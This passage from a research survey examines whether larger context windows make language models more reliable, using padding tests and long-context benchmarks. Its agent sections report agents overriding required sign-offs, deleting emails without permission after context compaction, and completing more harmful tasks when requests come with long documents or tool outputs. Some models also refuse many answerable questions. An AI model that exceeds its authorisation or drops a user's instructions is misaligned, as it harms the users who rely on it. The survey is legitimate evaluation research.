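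Models in the table could write at most about 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and Jain and Velingker name running out of tokens as the main cause of failure. Copying out the list would take about 128,000 tokens, so no model could check it string by string in writing.

Raising GPT-5.4's output limit to 128,000 tokens increased its accuracy on the basic task from 62% to 92%. It also improved a lot at finding the longest run, though it still scored well below its result on the basic task, and it barely improved with scattered decoys. The output limit therefore explains most of GPT-5.4's failures on the basic task but few of those with scattered decoys, at least up to 128,000 tokens. Given a limit of 64,000 tokens on five lists where it had run out, Opus either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

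Similar failures occur with ordinary language. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that need nearly every line of the input, such as how many of a large set of short texts belong to each category. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64.0% of the questions because its reasoning hit the output limit, although the input filled only a quarter of its window. GPT-5.2 answered about 17% of all questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the older GPT-5, because it refused more often. It attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right.

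### One model, many effective lengths

The HELMET scores show how much a model's effective length depends on the task. Here, effective length means the longest tested input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score at 8,000 tokens. On the needle test, GPT-4o still scores 100 at 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested, so its effective length is at least 128,000 tokens. On ranking search results, the 85% cutoff is a score of about 74. GPT-4o scores 80.5 at 16,000 tokens but 68.5 at 32,000, so its effective length is 16,000 tokens.

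*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that a model's effective context window can only be defined for a specific task. GPT-5 continued to do well at finding a single needle as the input grew. It scored 44.0 at 131,000 tokens on Oolong questions, where the work grows in proportion to the input. On a variant that requires comparing pairs of entries, the work grows with the square of the input, and GPT-5 scored 0.1 at only 32,000 tokens.

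All these lengths help a user decide how much text to give a model, but they don't all measure robustness. When a task takes more work as the input grows, a short effective length may only mean that the task became too hard, and the model might still handle the same amount of irrelevant text. RULER's effective lengths are averages over thirteen tasks, some of which take more work as the input grows and some of which don't. A model that passes at 64,000 tokens on average may fail much earlier on the hardest tasks.

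## Padding tests on agents: task success and refusals

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or an email program, reads the result and decides what to do next. What it reads and writes normally stays in its input, so a long job can fill the context window even if the original request was one sentence. Mistakes can also do more damage than in a quiz, since an agent that stops following its instructions may send an email or delete a file.

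*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used a padding test to measure whether agents still completed their tasks and refused harmful ones. It concluded that "increasing context capacity does not ensure robustness".

### The benchmark and the padding

The tasks come from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment. Each is paired with a benign task on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport and the benign task is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Each task uses two to eight tools, all simulated, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

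The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on a checklist of items such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. Completing part of the task earns partial credit. On the benign versions of the tasks, the same kind of score measures ordinary competence. The refusal rate is the share of runs in which a second model judges that the agent refused anywhere in its messages. An agent that searches for a forger and then declines to write to one counts as refusing but can still get credit for the search.

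Hadeliya and colleagues used 44 of the tasks in their easiest version, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, of four kinds:

- random tokens
- fiction that had nothing to do with the task
- articles on the task's general subject, such as one on propaganda for a disinformation task
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore

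The padding came either before the task, where a history of earlier work would be, or after it, where a user might add material to a request. The table shows the results as random padding after the task grew from 0 to 200,000 tokens (150,000 for GPT-5).

| Model | Window (tokens) | Score on benign tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points | rose up to 50,000 tokens, then returned to its starting level | fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
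| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | fell slightly from a low start | very high throughout |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,000,000 | 80% → 40% | fell to about a third | about 5% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, zero at 200,000 | collapsed over the same range | about 80% → 40% or 10% (the study gives both) |

Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed before the padding filled 5% of its context window, while DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the smallest window, was much steadier. GPT-4.1-nano's scores fell further in an additional run with 800,000 tokens of padding.

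The abstract claims more than the detailed results support. It says that models with windows of 1 to 2 million tokens lose more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both benign and harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast's results fit this claim. But an appendix describes GPT-4.1-nano's benign scores as relatively stable up to 100,000 tokens, and the table shows them halving at 200,000.

GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction, followed by articles on the subject, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Those descriptions compete with the real task, so they test more than the effect of length. Some were also harmful requests, which could affect refusals directly. Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmful tasks did not follow this order, but it refused most of those tasks from the start, so its scores could not fall much.

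Both models deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Padding after the task puts a long stretch of text between the task and the point where the agent starts work. Small models showed a similar pattern on ordinary problems, where blank padding usually did less harm before an intact problem than in the middle of it.

### Why refusals rose in one model and fell in another

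Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training differs, and suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They could not check this because they had no access to the models' internals.

The models' initial refusal rates may explain much of this. An agent can decline a task because it recognises the request as harmful, or because it can't make sense of its input. Long padding could plausibly make the first less likely and the second more likely. Grok 4 Fast initially refused about 80% of harmful tasks, so its rate had a lot of room to fall, while GPT-4.1-nano started at about 5% and had almost none.

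It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. According to the abstract, it dropped to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, which would mean Grok had nearly stopped refusing. But the results section describes the rate as half what it was before, which would be about 40%. That would leave both models near 40%, and one would expect them to converge like this if 200,000 random tokens had made the request almost irrelevant to the response.

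A rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. A safe agent refuses harmful tasks and carries out benign ones, so the useful quantity is the difference between the two refusal rates,

$$D=r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{benign}}$$

Suppose an agent refuses 5% of harmful tasks and no benign ones without padding, but 40% of harmful tasks and 35% of benign ones with padding. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks is eight times as high, but $D$ is still 5 points. The agent refuses more tasks of both kinds and is no better at telling them apart.

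With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original value, and refusals seem to explain only part of the drop. If refused runs had scored nothing and the other runs had gone as well as before, the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would have reduced the score to 0.60/0.95, or 63% of its original value. The score on the tasks the agent did attempt must therefore have fallen too, to about 0.33/0.63, or 53% of its original value. The benign score also fell by half, so the agent's loss of ability probably reduced the harm it did at least as much as the extra refusals did.

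Most refusals came right after the task description, but a small share came after the agent had already used a tool. This share grew with long padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses late may already have collected information for a harmful purpose.

Refusal rates are also hard to compare between these models because they were not all graded by the same judge. GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of three of the four models, including its own. Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4o with a stricter prompt for GPT-5, because GPT-5 often proposed a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright and the usual judge failed to detect this. The change of judge could explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and the others.

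### What four models can show about window size

Grok 4 Fast's collapse is another clear example of accuracy not staying flat as context grows, and in this sense a large context window does not ensure robustness.

The test can't show whether window size has any effect. Among the three models with long benign tests, the larger a model's window, the less of its score it kept. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce this order one time in six. The models also come from different developers and differ in training.

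Hadeliya and colleagues list a window of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1 but report scores with 200,000 tokens of padding, although they also write that they stopped at a model's limit if it was lower than 200,000. The service that ran the model may have accepted longer inputs, or it may have truncated them without notice. If it truncated them, DeepSeek received less padding than reported, and the results overstate its steadiness at 200,000 tokens. The comparison with Grok 4 Fast at 100,000 tokens would still hold, because an input of that size fits into either model's window.

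Random tokens are unlike anything in an agent's normal history, and fiction and encyclopaedia articles are not realistic histories either. Random tokens did more harm than ordinary prose for GPT-4.1-nano, but they probably don't explain Grok's collapse, since its scores with all four kinds of padding converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared real histories with filler. They collected 57 long coding sessions from volunteers and placed either part of a real session or meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure before an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge scored each response from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual tone of an assistant, which would normally disclaim having preferences. In tests of 23 models on one session, the real history lowered a model's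 average score by up to 0.83 points relative to filler, though one model scored 0.15 points higher. The shift often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily over the session.

Real histories changed the models' tone, which matters less than failing a task, but they also made some models break a simple instruction to output a single command and nothing else. When the models had to continue the same coding task, the real history improved their tool calls, presumably because it contained useful information. Tests that pad with filler can therefore miss both the harm and the benefit of a real history. These inputs were only about 30,000 characters long, or about 7,500 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about very long inputs.

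Using the easiest tasks probably makes the agents look better than they would in practice. Hadeliya and colleagues regard the scores as an upper limit, because agents without hints and detailed instructions would also have to plan.

### Harmful requests that come with a document

Long text also affects refusals in models that are not working as agents. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,543 requests designed to draw out unsafe responses and paired each with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models they tested gave fewer safe responses with the documents than without. The table shows five of them. Its last column is the square of the first, for reasons explained below.

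| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with documents | Request-alone rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The two rates are measured differently. With documents, Lu and colleagues ran every request twice, once with the request first and once with it last, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were. A request without documents has only one position, so it needed only one safe response. If the documents made no difference and the two responses were independent, the rate with documents would be the square of the rate without them. Two responses to the same request probably agree more often than independent ones would, so the stricter scoring probably lowers the rate by less than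 this. It could still explain up to three quarters of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no more than about a third for Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing the documents can also make a harmful request harmless, such as a request to summarize the methods in a text. The request alone is therefore not always a fair baseline.

Two further experiments separate the effect of content from that of length. In the first, Lu and colleagues gave four models the same requests with relevant documents, unrelated documents or random words, all of equal length. All four models were least safe with the relevant documents. The second experiment started with the most relevant paragraphs and then added less relevant ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first paragraphs and changed little after that, while the Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Length therefore seems to matter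 for some models, but a short relevant passage is enough to make others less safe.

The models in LongSafety are old, but newer ones show a similar weakness when they use tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Every model failed to refuse a larger share of requests with tools than without them. The failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

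Takehi and colleagues think that tool outputs bury the harmful request, noting that failures became more common with each additional tool call. This is weak evidence, because the models decided how many calls to make. A model that is about to refuse has little reason to call a tool, so refusals would cluster in the runs with few calls even if the length of the history had no effect. In a better test, they inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer, and failures fell by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool outputs seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the same image did as much harm as a working one.

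### Keeping to instructions in long runs

Most instructions that users give an agent don't involve harmful requests. For example, users ask it to keep a file's format or to check with them before sending anything. Several studies from 2026 test whether newer models keep following such instructions as their work gets longer.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) used 15 realistic office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. It kept the instructions the same and enlarged the material that the agent had to search. As this material grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, success fell from 96.0% to 34.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 72.0% to 38.7% for GPT-5.2. These drops overstate the effect of length, because a timetable with more courses also takes more work to compile.

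In one failed run, an agent was told to keep the column names of an existing table but invented its own without opening the table. Another agent fetched the first 100 products from a catalogue of more than 200, found no match and stopped. This resembles how reasoning models check less when their input is padded. Zeng and colleagues found such lapses mainly in long runs, but they give examples and no counts. Letting GPT-5.2 process tool outputs with code, so that only the results entered its input, raised its success rate at 128,000 tokens to 49.3%.

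As a session gets longer, some models break prohibitions more often but keep following requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes a simulated debugging session in which agents read a file with eight formatting rules, continued working, and then wrote a report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with rule-by-rule results showed the same pattern. The third, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules.

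All this happened within about 35,000 tokens, far below the limits of leading models. Gamage attributes it to diluted attention but did not measure attention. The agent's own output may be part of the reason, since each report or message that includes the incident number gives the agent an example to copy, while obeying a ban produces no such example.

Gamage also ran a padding control on two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, raised the rate of broken prohibitions by 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. Neutral descriptions that were somewhat longer caused at most 38% of that increase, so content again mattered more than length in these models.

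An agent can also break a rule that it still remembers. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited other kinds of answer. The average rate at which models met both the rule and the request fell only slightly over these short conversations, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Averages for individual models ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

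Zhu and Yuan asked the model to restate the rule in a separate copy of each conversation. It could do so in 88.6% of the cases where it had failed. Similarly, in some padding tests, small models recited a problem perfectly in a separate run but could not solve it.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found the same when it gave 12 open models agent tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a required sign-off. The system urged them to continue whenever they stopped. Almost all violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output, and in most of the runs examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. A larger window would not help with such failures, because the rule was already in the input.

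### Instructions lost in a summary

Long-running agents often use compaction to keep their input short, which creates another way to lose an instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

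In the inbox experiment, the summary preserved the instruction in 25 of 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%). Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The experiment lacks a control in which the agent receives the same "continue" message with its full history, so the message may have caused some of the deletions.

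In a larger test with several summarising methods, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Summaries of longer histories lost more. On one collection of agent histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but gpt-oss-120b preserved about 36% at 100,000. A larger window lets an agent work longer before it needs a summary, but the summary then has to cover more text and may drop more of the user's instructions.

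Newer models don't always lose standing instructions when their context is compacted. In one long session in *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 went through a compaction with a 200,000-token window and still got full marks on a memory test that included its rules, as it did with a million-token window. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of standing instructions by having a small model pick them out of the user's messages and attach them to the summary.

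## Comparisons across models: window size against measured reliability

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash both accept about a million tokens. Near that limit, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on a test of telling similar passages apart, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 26.6% on Google's version of the test. Window size can't explain any of this gap because the windows are about equal, and differences between the two versions of the test probably explain only a small part of it.

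Comparisons across models help test whether a model with a larger window does better on the same input. They are difficult to make because most leading models now have windows of similar size and laboratories measure reliability in slightly different ways.

### MRCR: several texts that fit the same description

OpenAI and Google both report scores on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* traces the test to *Michelangelo*, a paper by Vodrahalli, Ontanon and colleagues, who wanted a synthetic test of long-context reasoning that a program could score. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's current version hides several requests of identical form, and their replies, in a large amount of other text. The model must reproduce the reply to one of these requests, identified by its position among them.

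In a small version of the test, a user asks for a poem about the sea, a riddle about bread, another poem about the sea, a poem about snow, and a third poem about the sea. The user then asks the model to repeat the second sea poem word for word. All three sea poems match the description, so the model has to work out which came second. The snow poem is a distractor that a careless reader might count by mistake.

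In a plain needle test, the question's wording is enough to find the answer, but in MRCR it only narrows the choice. MRCR is still fairer than the experiments with contradictory secret codes, because the order of the texts determines which one is right.

The score depends on how closely the response matches the right text. If a model picks the right text with probability $p$, and copying a wrong one earns an average score of $s$, its expected score is

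$$p+(1-p)\,s$$

A model that finds all eight needles but chooses among them at random scores at least 12.5%. With two needles, it scores at least 50%. LLM Stats lists five models on the two-needle version with inputs of up to a million tokens. Their average score is 40%, and the best is 60%. The typical model therefore did worse than one that found both texts and chose at random, so it must often have failed to find or copy either of them.

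### Scores near a million tokens

For the eight-needle version, OpenAI has published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) covers three Gemini models, and Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the table Google released with Gemini 3 Pro. In the table below, "shorter inputs" means 256,000 to 512,000 tokens for the OpenAI models and an average over lengths up to 128,000 tokens for the Gemini models. The ratio is the score near a million tokens divided by the score on shorter inputs.

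| Model | Shorter inputs | Near a million tokens | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 0.96 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | 0.81 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 54.0% | 0.59 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | 26.6% | 0.34 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 26.3% | 0.31 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 26.3% | 0.34 | Kellogg |
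| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 16.4% | 0.28 | Kellogg |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at a million tokens is barely above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight texts at random, while GPT-6 Astra makes hardly any mistakes.

With a threshold of 85%, GPT-6 Astra passes even in the longest band. GPT-5.6 Sol passes at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but not beyond. Gemini 3.6 Flash passes on its average score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens but falls far short at a million. Gemini 3.5 Flash misses the threshold even on the shorter inputs. All four models accept about a million tokens, but their effective lengths on this one task range from under 128,000 to more than 512,000.

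A model that leads on shorter inputs may not keep its lead on longer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 7.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash up to 128,000 tokens, but the two are level at a million. Scores at 128,000 tokens are therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for documents near a million tokens.

After GPT-6 Astra's results, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" with language models. That seems about right for this task, but it is much less certain that the skill carries over to others. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 91.5% on MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, yet the GPT-5.6 models could only guess at Tran and Saparov's longer citation chains. MRCR problems are also easy to generate in bulk, so a developer could train a model on very similar ones.

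### GraphWalks: following links through a list

GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, requires several dependent steps. The model is given a long list of links between randomly named points and must answer questions about the network these links form.

Suppose the list has six links: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D, C to E, and E to F. In one kind of question, the model must name the points a breadth-first search reaches after a given number of steps, called the depth. From A, the first step leads to B and C, and the second to D and E, so the answer at depth two is D and E. The model has to find where the first set of links leads before it can look for the second set. In the other kind, the model must name a point's parents, meaning the points that link directly to it. The parents of D are B and C, and one pass through the list is enough to find them.

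The usual score is F1, which penalises both missing points and wrong ones. With $P$ for the share of the model's answers that are correct and $R$ for the share of correct points that it names,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the model answers the depth-two question with D alone, $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. If it answers with D, E and F, $P$ is 0.67 and $R$ is 1, so F1 is 0.8. An average F1 of 80 therefore doesn't mean the model answered 80% of the questions perfectly.

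Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, lists GraphWalks scores from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos Preview scored 74.3 at a million tokens, according to an online summary of the same system card. All three models can read a million tokens, so here too window size does not explain the differences in reliability.

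Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents questions at a million tokens, 18 points higher than on the breadth-first search questions. The inputs were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. The extra steps in breadth-first search probably explain it, although the two sets of questions may also differ in how many nodes make up an answer.

GraphWalks and MRCR don't isolate length as well as a padding test does. A longer GraphWalks input contains more links that the model may have to rule out. MRCR is closer to a fixed task because the number of matching texts stays at eight, but a longer conversation also contains more texts that nearly match. Part of the decline with length on both tests may therefore come from these extra links and near matches.

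### Whole programming jobs

Anthropic's more recent system cards use a different long-context test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, relies on ProgramBench and has neither MRCR nor GraphWalks in its long-context section. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way without using the internet or tools that recover the original code. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour.

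Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program failed too many tests. On the rest, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

Anthropic says that ProgramBench resembles practical work and that some runs use the full million tokens. This makes it a better guide than GraphWalks to whether a model can finish a large programming job. But Anthropic gives a single average over runs of many lengths, so the score doesn't show whether accuracy falls as the window fills. A model could score 87% by doing equally well at every length, or by doing very well on small programs and badly on large ones.

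The gaps between models are also smaller on ProgramBench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a version in which the agent had five attempts, each starting from the code left by the previous one and with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. Mythos 5 scored 84% after one attempt and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. On GraphWalks at a million tokens, the same two models were 11 points apart. The weaker model may be less far behind on ProgramBench because an agent can test its code and correct mistakes, which GraphWalks doesn't allow.

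Agents don't necessarily use the whole window. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a web-search benchmark with a total budget of up to 10 million tokens, it used compaction whenever the input reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the model's window. Anthropic doesn't explain this limit, but cost may have been a reason. OpenAI has added a feature to its coding product Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra take notes and search earlier context windows instead of relying on repeated summaries. The agent's reliability then depends partly on the notes and the search.

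### Why scores from different laboratories don't line up

Google's two figures for each model measure different things. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the score for 128,000 tokens is cumulative, while the score for a million is for that length alone. A model that scored 100% at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens but 60% at 128,000 would average 92%, which hides the drop at the end. The ratios for the Gemini models in the table are therefore not strictly retention, and they don't show how steeply accuracy falls between 128,000 tokens and a million.

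OpenAI's highest figure covers a band from 512,000 to a million tokens. If accuracy falls with length, the average over this band is higher than the score at a full million. OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra limits the input to 922,000 tokens, so problems that long wouldn't fit. OpenAI ran its tests either through its API or in a research environment, where the limit may be different.

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes a model look slightly better than it is. If a band had 100 problems, each scored as simply right or wrong, the standard error of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8% would be

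$$\sqrt{\frac{0.738\times0.262}{100}}\approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 points. With five effort levels of equal true accuracy and independent errors, the best result would on average be about 5 points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because a difficult problem tends to be difficult at every effort level. It could not account for GPT-6 Astra's lead of 22.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, since both scores were chosen in the same way.

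One laboratory's scores for the same model can change between reports. In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.6% at up to 128,000 tokens. A month later, its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported 81.5% on what appears to be the same test. Neither document explains the change, which might come from a different effort setting or a technical fault in one run. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.8% in both documents. A gap of less than ten points between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, particularly when one of the companies did the testing.

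### Different windows, same input

Kellogg's copy of the Gemini 3 Pro launch table allows a small comparison of models with different windows. Two of its models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted a million tokens. For the other two, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google marked that length as not supported. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which all four could read, the scores were:

| Model | Accepted a million tokens in Google's test | MRCR, average up to 128,000 tokens |
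|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 47.1% |

When each larger-window model is paired with each smaller-window model, the one with the larger window scores higher in three of the four pairs. That fits the claim, but if window size had no bearing on the scores, a result at least this favorable would still occur by chance one time in three. The exception is GPT-5.1, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model several months older. Google also chose the models and ran the test, and its own new model came first.

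Older results give less support to the claim that a larger context window makes a model more robust. In RULER, models with million-token windows had effective lengths ranging from under 4,000 tokens, for a small open model, to over 128,000. A developer can therefore give a small model a very large window without making the model able to use it.

Comparisons are also misleading when each model is tested up to its own limit. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that the published accuracy curve for GPT-5.2 ended at 256,000 tokens, which the survey gives as the size of the model's window. GPT-5.4 had a window of a million tokens, and its curve showed accuracy falling beyond 256,000. GPT-5.4's curve looks worse, but GPT-5.2 could not be tested on inputs that long.

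Averaging each model's scores over all the lengths tested within its own window can mislead. In an invented example, Model A has a window of 256,000 tokens and scores 90% at 128,000 tokens and 80% at 256,000, for an average of 85%. Model B has a window of a million tokens and scores 95% at 128,000, 90% at 256,000, 75% at 512,000 and 50% at a million, for an average of 77.5%. Model B has the lower average even though it scores higher at both lengths the models share. It is also the only one of the two with a window large enough for a whole document of 500,000 tokens.

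### Windows and reliability over time

The best evidence that large windows and reliability go together is that both have increased in leading models over several years. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo had windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and often missed an answer in the middle of 20 passages. GPT-6 Astra's window is more than 60 times as large as the bigger of these, and the model can pick the right one of eight matching texts out of more than half a million tokens.

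A causal link is also plausible. Developers normally train a model on longer texts to make it usable with a larger window, and this training may make it more reliable on texts of moderate length too. A larger window would then be a sign of useful training, even if the limit itself had no effect.

But nearly everything else changed over the same years. Newer models have usually had more or better training data, and many of them reason at length before they answer, which allows them to list the matching texts and count them. Some are also larger. Suppose that a model's score $s$ depends on the logarithm of its window $w$ and on its release date $t$, which stands in for all the other improvements:

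$$s=\alpha+\beta w+\gamma t+\varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the window, $\gamma$ is the improvement per year from everything else, and $\varepsilon$ is unrelated noise. Someone who compares scores with windows and ignores the date will not measure $\beta$. The slope will instead come out close to

$$\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(w,t)}{\mathrm{var}(w)}$$

The fraction is the number of years that correspond to each step up in window size. If windows grow tenfold every year and scores rise by 20 points a year for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of each tenfold increase will be 20 points even when $\beta$ is zero.

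Google's recent models help separate window size from reliability, because their maximum window stayed roughly constant while their scores rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a million-token window in February 2024, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the same size for a model that Google released in September 2026. Between those releases, Google's scores on eight-needle MRCR at a million tokens rose from 16.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 54.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports scores between 22.1% and 26.6% for three Gemini models, and most of the gain came with the next release.

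That release comes closest to a controlled comparison among these products. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept its million-token window, and refers readers to the older model's documentation for the architecture and training data. The MRCR score at a million tokens rose from 26.6% to 54.0%, and the average up to 128,000 tokens rose from 77.3% to 91.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google built on 3.6 Flash with the same window, then reached 97.0% on the shorter inputs. Google credits "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" for the newer model in general but doesn't say what raised its MRCR score.

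Reliability on long inputs can therefore improve a great deal without a larger window. Google kept the window the same size across these releases, so they don't show whether enlarging it affects reliability.

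## Experiments that change the window size of one model

Changing the window size of a single model avoids most of the differences that confound comparisons between products. This makes it the most direct test of whether a larger window makes a model more reliable, as long as the inputs fit into both versions.

Changing a model's window usually changes other things too, because the model needs further training before it can use positions it wasn't trained on. Some researchers have trained matched versions of a model with different windows. Others have limited the input length of an already trained model. These experiments answer somewhat different questions, because training changes what the model has learned, while a limit changes only the text it receives.

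### How developers enlarge a window

The first Llama models, which Meta released in 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested them beyond that limit by measuring perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. Ordinary training on longer texts hardly helped. After 10,000 steps, the model could retrieve a number from at most 2,560 tokens back.

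At distances longer than any in the training texts, attention scores can become enormous. Position interpolation avoids such distances by rescaling the positions. If $L$ is the old window and $L'$ the new one, the model treats position $m$ as

$$m'=m\cdot\frac{L}{L'}$$

To extend a window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000, the developer divides every position by eight, so position 16,000 becomes position 2,000. This keeps every distance within the old maximum, but neighbouring tokens are now an eighth of a position apart, and the model wasn't trained on fractional positions. Chen and colleagues prove, however, that the attention score at a fractional position stays close to the scores at the whole positions on either side, so the model needs little training to adapt. They used about 1,000 steps.

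In most tests, 200 training steps were enough for the extended models to retrieve a five-digit number from anywhere in the new window, up to 32,768 tokens. The standard was low, though, since a model needed only two successes in ten attempts to pass at a given distance.

### Why models learn long distances poorly

Even inside the window, a model gets far more practice with short distances than with long ones. In a text of $L$ tokens, the number of token pairs at distance $i$ is

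$$f(i)=L-i$$

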